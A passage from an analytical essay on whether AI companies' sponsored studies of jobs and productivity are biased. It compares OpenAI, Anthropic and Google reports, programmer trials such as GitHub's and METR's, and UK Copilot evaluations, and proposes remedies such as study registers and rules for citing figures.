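OpenAI then summarised the report on its website, and some of the details changed. Richmond wrote that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in the jobs most at risk as in jobs "facing less immediate pressure". OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) compares use in the jobs most at risk with use in "the workforce more broadly". These claims differ because if use were three times as high in the riskiest 18 per cent of jobs as in all the others, it would be only 2.2 times the average for the whole workforce.

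The summary also lists software developers among the jobs that will reorganise. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), a news story about the same research, gives them as an example of jobs that could expand, so a programmer's impression of OpenAI's view would depend on which account they read. Richmond names software development as work for which demand would grow a lot if it became cheaper, which fits the news story better.

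Since early 2024, unemployment has risen more in some of the occupations less exposed to AI than in those most at risk. In its summary, OpenAI is careful to say that this doesn't prove AI has had no effect, because the first signs may be in hiring, pay or entry-level jobs.

OpenAI has continued to publish about work. *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (June 2026) applies the framework to Europe, and *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes how employees take on tasks outside their usual roles. OpenAI's website lists both, along with the summary of the jobs report, under "Global Affairs", the department Lehane headed at the time of the dispute.

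In November 2026 OpenAI and Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, published research on freelance work. The introduction to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* mentions shifting demand, new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Researchers featured in UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, also used Upwork data, covering nearly 50,000 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. They emphasised that AI seems to make freelancers more interchangeable, so those with the best credentials may lose some of their advantage. The two teams asked different questions, and both could be right. But a company selling AI tools would rather advertise the first study's findings, even though a freelance translator would probably find the second's more useful.

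This record makes it less plausible that OpenAI simply suppressed research. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't see what OpenAI chose not to publish, and the WIRED story may have encouraged the company to release more.

### How do Anthropic and Google compare?

In March 2026 Anthropic's economists compared unemployment rates for the quarter of American workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI and the 30 per cent whose jobs weren't exposed at all. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. But the smallest difference the analysis could detect was about one percentage point. A quarter of the workforce is roughly 40 million people, so some 400,000 extra unemployed could have gone undetected.

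The researchers found a possible effect on young people. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. Some of them may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to university.

Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. An analysis published by Brookings, a think tank, found no pattern of increasing AI exposure among the unemployed. A brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. This broad agreement between two AI companies and two outside groups is some evidence against a large sponsor effect, but a company would have trouble publishing a very different answer about unemployment. Anthropic's unemployment figures, for example, come from a US government survey that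 anyone can download.

Forecasts leave researchers more freedom. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three futures for the American economy without assigning them probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives some of the figures in the table.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
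|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks for which people use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher because of AI | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people in office and professional jobs is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The economy is 32 per cent larger, so that smaller share equals about 59 per cent of the original economy. Workers as a group therefore gain nothing from the extra output, which all goes to the owners of capital. None of the four sponsored forecasts compared earlier includes an outcome this unfavourable.

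Korinek and colleagues also list what their model leaves out, including financial crises, advances in robotics, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further job losses. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as other electricians, although people who change occupation often take a pay cut. These omissions make the extreme scenario look better than it might be. The model also leaves out the value of AI in the home, and although it lets AI speed up research, it omits some of the ways in which research and automation could reinforce each other. Those omissions make the scenario look worse than it might be.

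The paper also leaves out catastrophic risks. Earlier work on growth and extinction by Charles Jones, its second author, shows that economists can at least model such risks. Axios notes that three Anthropic researchers had warned of an existential threat to humanity in the same week.

At Google, Iscenko and colleagues were much more reassuring about white-collar jobs than Anthropic was, partly because the two companies count different things. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that AI automates and half weight to tasks where AI only helps. Its automated tasks include those done through the service that lets businesses build its models into their own software. Google's detailed analysis excluded its equivalent service.

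Suppose clerks in an insurance office spend 40 per cent of their time on letters that they draft with a chatbot, and 20 per cent on claims that software now processes automatically. If the chatbot work counts at half weight and the automated work counts in full, the job's exposure is 40 per cent (0.5 × 40 + 20). Leaving out the automated work reduces it to 20 per cent. Two honest teams could therefore report different exposure figures for the same office.

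It is also difficult to say which findings would favour the sponsor. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company could benefit from a forecast of mass unemployment, because it implies that the product is very powerful. According to eWeek, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. But the same forecast could also bring Anthropic higher taxes and angry customers. A researcher who wanted to sort these studies into "favourable" and "unfavourable", as Lesser and colleagues did for soft drinks, would first have to decide which findings count as favourable.

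Company and independent research are also hard to separate. OpenAI brings professors onto its team part-time as "economists in residence". The acknowledgements in Anthropic's scenarios paper include David Autor, a visiting fellow in Google's programme. They also include Tom Cunningham and Daron Acemoglu, who made the lowest of the growth estimates compared earlier.

### Productivity trials by companies and by others

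Trials of programmers offer a better test, because companies and an independent group have both measured how much faster people work with AI. The most famous result, GitHub's "55 per cent", comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which tested Copilot, a GitHub product that suggests code as people type. Microsoft owns GitHub, and three of the four researchers worked for one of the two companies. The researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. That group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 89 per cent.

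METR, the nonprofit that Cunningham later joined, got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that those projects needed, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

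METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many participants did not submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

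Two other company studies are less well known. *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that Google engineers finished a realistic task about 21 per cent faster with AI, again with a wide margin of error. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers randomly chosen to receive Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company completed 26 per cent more tasks.

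The table converts time savings into extra work per hour, so a task that takes half as long counts as a 100 per cent gain.

| Trial | Who ran it | People and work | AI | Work done with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub, Microsoft and MIT | 95 freelancers, one simple program | Copilot, 2022 | 126% more |
| Cui and colleagues | Microsoft and academics | 4,867 programmers, everyday work | Copilot, 2022–23 | 26% more |
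| Paradis and colleagues | Google | 96 Google engineers, one realistic task | Google's own tools, 2024 | 27% more |
| Becker and colleagues | METR | 16 experts, 246 tasks on their own projects | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16% less |
| METR's second trial, returning programmers | METR | Tasks on their own projects | Late 2025 tools | 22% more |
| METR's second trial, new recruits | METR | Tasks on their own projects | Late 2025 tools | 4% more |

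Different tasks are a likely reason for the very large gap between GitHub's result and METR's first one. A small program that thousands of people have written before is close to ideal for a language model. An expert who knows a huge project well has much less to gain, and may lose time correcting suggestions that don't fit. Newer models can't explain the gap, because METR used the better AI.

GitHub could have chosen an easy task to get a large number. But Microsoft researchers also helped run the trial on everyday work, and published a gain about a fifth as large. Press coverage has favoured GitHub's 55 per cent figure, so readers are more likely to have seen the less realistic result.

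METR's two trials show how much results can change when the organisation stays the same. Among the returning programmers, the estimated effect of AI went from 16 per cent less work to 22 per cent more in under a year. Better models and more practice with them probably account for much of that change, although the selection of tasks makes it hard to say how much. The second trial is about a year old, and AI agents can now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so none of the figures in the table is a good estimate of AI's effect on programmers' work at the end of 2026.

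### Two government trials of the same product

Two UK government evaluations come even closer to a controlled comparison, since they had nearly the same funder, product and timing. Both tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Word, Excel and similar programs, in late 2024. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 civil servants and reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot in the Department for Business and Trade* (2025) that it had no firm evidence of higher productivity.

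The findings differ mainly because the evaluators measured different things. The 26 minutes is civil servants' own estimate of the time they saved. The business department also surveyed its staff, most of whom were satisfied with the tool, but it then observed some of them doing set tasks. Those with Copilot produced slides faster but to a lower standard, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The observed group was small, so this isn't strong evidence that Copilot was useless. It does show that what people report can differ from their measured performance, as it also did in METR's first trial.

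Neither evaluator was trying to sell Copilot, though ministers who had promised large savings from AI would have preferred the first result. OpenAI says its own tools save workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, around twice the Government Digital Service's estimate. Both figures come from asking users. But OpenAI surveyed people at companies that had chosen to pay for its product, and they may have more suitable work or more enthusiasm than the average civil servant, so the gap could exist without any bias on OpenAI's part.

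### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published a briefing on claims about AI and productivity in public services. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), by the institute's associate director, describes six findings. The one about sponsors is that AI companies shape much of what researchers study and how they present the results, and that too often the companies are "mark(et)ing their own homework".

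The other findings apply regardless of who funds the study. Studies count the time or money saved, but rarely check whether services get better or include the lifetime cost of the technology. Positive figures get the headlines, and researchers don't return to pilot schemes to see what happened later. Some studies ask an AI model which jobs AI can do, but don't consult the people who do those jobs.

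Parker also criticises surveys that ask people how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that they lost time. Suppose that out of 100 employees, 50 save half an hour a day, 30 notice no change and 20 lose half an hour. The average saving is 9 minutes. If the 20 who lost time have to tick "no time saved", the survey average would be 15 minutes.

The institute's own research with social workers shows why saved time is hard to interpret. AI that transcribes meetings helped them with paperwork, and they hoped to spend the time with the families they look after. Some managers suggested giving them more cases instead. Larger caseloads might raise productivity at first but lower it later if care got worse or exhausted staff resigned.

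*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the briefing also warns about software that civil servants use to produce productivity estimates automatically. If the method behind it is flawed, the software will repeat the flaw in every department that uses it. That danger doesn't depend on a sponsor. *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* (Digital Watch) reports that the institute was concerned about government communications and third-party analyses as well as industry reports.

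Parker writes that the briefing isn't meant to single out particular studies. That is fair to the researchers, but it limits what the briefing can show about sponsorship. The briefing offers an expert judgement about common weaknesses in the evidence and doesn't compare the savings reported by sponsored and independent studies.

### Has anyone tested the effect of funding directly?

No published meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) appears to have tested whether findings about AI and productivity vary with the funder. Nobody seems to have compared trials of the same AI tool on the same kind of work, some funded by its maker and some by a competitor, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs.

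Comparing the programming trials' average results by sponsor can mislead, because most of the difference comes from two studies that also differ in the task, the people and the AI. The three trials with company researchers report an average gain of 60 per cent, while METR's three estimates average 3 per cent. Without GitHub's trial, which used a simple program, and METR's first trial, the averages are about 27 and 13 per cent, and that gap is well within the trials' margins of error.

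AI studies could still have a sponsor effect as large as those found in medicine or education. If company trials overstated the gains by a third, a true improvement of 20 per cent would appear as 27 per cent, and these trials are too imprecise to show the difference. Selective publication would be even harder to detect, because AI companies can run trials on their own staff and customers whenever they like, and no public register records the ones they decide not to publish.

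## What would make these studies more reliable for public decisions?

A public register would at least show which studies a company had started and never released. Medicine has one, and the evidence suggests that it helped. Other remedies apply later, when researchers write up a study or a minister quotes it. The easiest is for officials to name the original source, the sponsor and the main caveat whenever they cite a figure. UK public bodies are already supposed to do most of this, but often don't.

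### Registering a study before it starts

Researchers who register a clinical trial record its main question, method and outcome measures before they recruit patients. The United States opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers did not register their trials until leading medical journals announced they would not publish unregistered ones. Between May and October 2005, as the journals' deadline passed, the number of trials on the register rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

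Findings seem to have changed too. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration is a plausible reason, because researchers who have already named their main outcome can't easily swap it for one that looks better. But ordinary treatment also improved over those decades, leaving less for a new drug to add. Because the trials were publicly funded, they provide little evidence about the effects of industry sponsorship.

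Somebody also has to check published results against the registered plans. A team led by the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre compared 67 clinical trials in five leading journals with the researchers' original plans and found misreported outcomes in 58 of them.

A register of AI impact studies could record each study's sponsor, question and formula, along with a promise to publish. Its main benefit would be to reveal forecasts that sponsors pay for but don't release. It would be less effective at preventing inputs chosen to suit the sponsor than trial registers are in medicine. A drug company doesn't know a trial's result when it registers the trial, but a consultancy can try several adoption rates in a spreadsheet and then register the one its client likes.

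### Putting somebody between the sponsor and the researchers

The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute in Boston since 1980 to support research on air pollution, and the institute chooses the researchers. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two studies that linked fine-particle air pollution to early deaths. The institute hired a separate team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Car makers can't have welcomed that, so the arrangement held up in at least one difficult case, though one case can't show how often such an arrangement changes a result.

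A body of this kind could also agree on a study's scope with the sponsor, as public authorities can for the environmental assessment of a power station. This would delay the study, and a committee that has to satisfy everyone may choose dull questions.

Britain has a possible candidate in the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and DSIT introduced in June 2026. Chaired by Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, it will commission outside research and work with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which have signed a joint statement of collaboration. The AI Economics Institute (2026) acknowledges in its prospectus that existing models "tend to rely on untested assumptions" about how quickly firms adopt AI and where displaced workers go. It plans to test how much the results depend on those assumptions.

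But the institute is part of a government that has its own reasons to like large growth figures. It takes its research questions from the government's policy priorities and promises to publish only "selected analysis". An unwelcome forecast could go unpublished, just as it could at a company. The institute could remove much of the doubt about this by listing every project it begins.

### Publishing the inputs and the range

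DSIT published its five equations, so anyone with a spreadsheet can find and correct the problem with their starting year. Nobody can check or correct Google's £400 billion figure this way. Publishing inputs takes little extra work once a model exists. A consultancy may not want to give away a method it sells, but it could publish the inputs and keep its software private.

Companies can also publish wide ranges when they choose to. Anthropic's three scenarios have the US economy growing by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year, according to *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Leam, 2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. The highest is comparable to the growth that took China from poverty to an advanced economy in 25 years.

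Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly. A bigger weakness of ranges is that people can quote only one end, as the UK government did when it announced only the top of DSIT's range.

Sponsors could report omitted effects in a format that the UK government recommends. Its Green Book advises officials to summarise each option in a table of the costs and benefits they can price, those they can't, the risks, and who gains or loses. Public First could have filled in such a table for the £400 billion figure, with "not estimated" in several rows, and readers would have seen the gaps at once.

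### From a gross estimate to a net one

Officials who want to spend significant public money must follow the Green Book, which includes corrections for several of the problems in sponsored studies. When they assess effects on a particular place, they must consider deadweight and displacement, where one area's gain is a neighbouring area's loss. They must also adjust for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate a project's costs and delivery time and overestimate its benefits.

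Suppose a council wants £10 million for an AI training centre that it expects to produce benefits worth £20 million.

| Correction | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Council's first estimate | £20m | £10m |
| 40 per cent of the gain would have happened anyway | £12m | £10m |
| A quarter of the rest is work won from firms in the next town | £9m | £10m |
| Past schemes delivered 20 per cent less and cost 10 per cent more than forecast | £7.2m | £11m |

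The return on each pound spent falls from £2 to about 65p. The centre might still be worth building if it had important benefits that nobody could price, and officials may not reject a proposal just because its ratio is low.

The size of the last correction should be based on how earlier forecasts compared with what happened. Hardly any such comparisons exist for AI impact studies, because most of their target years are still to come. Sponsors could start a record by publishing the adoption rate and hours saved that they expect in each year, then checking them against the actual figures.

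Officials must also calculate "switching values", the Green Book's term for the break-even points of their preferred option. A sponsored forecast could do the equivalent by stating how low adoption would have to be for the headline figure to halve.

Under the Green Book, officials may not use changes in GDP or GVA to choose between options, since few proposals are large enough to move the whole economy and nobody can credibly estimate the difference. But the guidance leaves a gap by letting them use such figures to explain why the government should act at all, which is how Matt Clifford used Google's £400 billion figure in the Action Plan.

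Mandatory guidance doesn't always change habits either. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) listed a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios and overly long, complicated guidance among the problems it had to fix. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* also lists "ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change", which is a problem for using the Green Book on AI. A method that works for a bypass may miss the effects of a technology that creates new industries, so its net estimate could be too low.

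### Rules for quoting a figure

In October 2025 the UK's statistics regulator expanded its code of practice to include standards for using figures in public. The standards cover research and economic modelling as well as official statistics, and they apply to speeches, blogs and press releases. They therefore apply to Public First's estimate once a public body repeats it.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis* include questions for officials to ask first, such as whether the source is public and whether the figure has limitations. According to the regulator's *Regulatory guidance on intelligent transparency* (2022, updated May 2026), they should then cite the source and explain the caveats clearly. The regulator also objects to cherry-picking figures and to presenting them with undue certainty.

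Government press releases usually didn't cite sources for their statistics when the standards were introduced. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Intelligent transparency* (2025) examined all 80 press releases that UK ministerial departments and the devolved governments published in one week of July 2025. The releases referred to data or statistics 209 times, naming the source 36 times (17 per cent) and linking to it 18 times (9 per cent). Government press officers told the regulator that citing sources wasn't standard practice but would be a straightforward improvement.

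That count came three months before the new standards, so it can't show whether they work. The regulator is developing automated checks that could show this. Early signs from AI policy are mixed. In January 2026, DSIT published its method the same day it announced its estimate, in line with the standards, but Skills England's blog post that day gave no source for the £400 billion.

At the Department for Business and Trade, analysts had to approve any press release with analytical content, and a group of analysts and press officers met every month to find errors in the department's public statements, correct them and keep a log. The Office for Statistics Regulation found no other department that monitored itself in this way. It credits these efforts with greater awareness and stronger oversight, but gives no count of errors before and after.

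These checks need staff, and the regulator names DSIT among the departments whose small statistics teams struggle to publish supporting analysis in time. Training only statisticians won't help much. When the regulator asked 18 heads of statistics who needed the most support, 14 chose special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, and 13 chose communications staff. By October 2026, Kanishka Narayan was answering questions for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which appears to combine the two departments. If the monthly group survived the change, it could now check claims about AI too.

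The rules on sponsored figures also need to be more specific. The press release on the "skills gap" cited the Action Plan as its source, but that didn't show who had paid for the estimate. Officials should have to name the original study and its funder. Narayan's answer to the UK Parliament named both, and included the government's newer range, in about 100 words.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations

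The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing of May 2026, by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies, is about AI in public services, but much of its advice applies to national forecasts too. Parker sets out four recommendations:

- Report ranges and conflicting estimates instead of a single headline figure.
- Measure what matters, including service quality, error rates and who benefits, over longer periods.
- Combine methods, for example by checking the time that people say they saved against observation, and by asking workers to review forecasts of automation.
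- Treat each result as specific to its setting, since the same tool may save time in one office and add work in another.

The institute also wants more independent research and transparent methods, as Digital Watch reports, and measurement built into AI projects from the start.

The third recommendation has the clearest evidence. In the two government evaluations of Microsoft's Copilot, civil servants reported much more positive results than observers found. Observation is expensive, though, and the group observed was small.

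A single estimate can help justify spending billions and, in the briefing's words as quoted by Markson, "lock in technology choices for years to come". The government doesn't appear to have published a response to the briefing. The AI Economics Institute opened four weeks later and shares some of the briefing's concerns, but it wasn't a reply, since Parker had already welcomed the plan for the institute.

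### A headline sentence with its caveats restored

Clifford wrote in the Action Plan that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A version with the missing information takes 41 words:

In a 2023 study paid for by Google, Public First estimated that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value for the UK by 2030. The government's estimate is £55–140 billion. Neither estimate allows for job losses or adoption costs.

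The range has to come from the government because Public First didn't publish one for this estimate. The new version still doesn't mention that "value" and GVA aren't quite the same, or that the government's figure covers more than generative AI. It is also too long for the top of a press release, where "Google-funded study puts AI gain at £400bn, government at £55–140bn" would be enough.

### Would strict rules leave governments with fewer estimates?

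Ministers may have had to rely on industry-sponsored studies in 2023, but they now have DSIT's model and the IMF's. The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes work on a new official measure. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* estimates that AI could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The institute has public research funding, and its range falls within both DSIT's and BCG's.

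Data are harder to replace than forecasts, and the AI Economics Institute depends on companies to provide them. More than 20 large employers have agreed to give it data about AI in their workplaces. The four AI companies have promised to "share insights", but their joint statement doesn't specify any data that they will hand over. If publishing became a legal risk or an administrative burden, the companies could easily share less.

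The example of medicine is only partly reassuring. Drug companies accepted trial registration because they need published trials to persuade regulators and doctors. AI companies don't need GDP forecasts to sell chatbots, so a strict law might push sponsors towards opinion polls and blog posts, which have even less method to check.

A milder rule would copy the medical journals. Companies could publish whatever they liked, but the government would use a figure in a national strategy only if the sponsor had disclosed its inputs and registered the study. This would give companies that wanted to influence policy a good reason to comply. Officials would be responsible for naming sponsors and caveats, which they could do in one sentence.

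Requiring documentation could do harm if the same rules applied to everyone, because a group of freelance illustrators with a survey of lost commissions probably couldn't manage the paperwork. The UK government already tells officials to match the effort they put into a proposal to its scale, cost and risk. By the same principle, a claim about £400 billion should need much more documentation than a claim about one trade's income.
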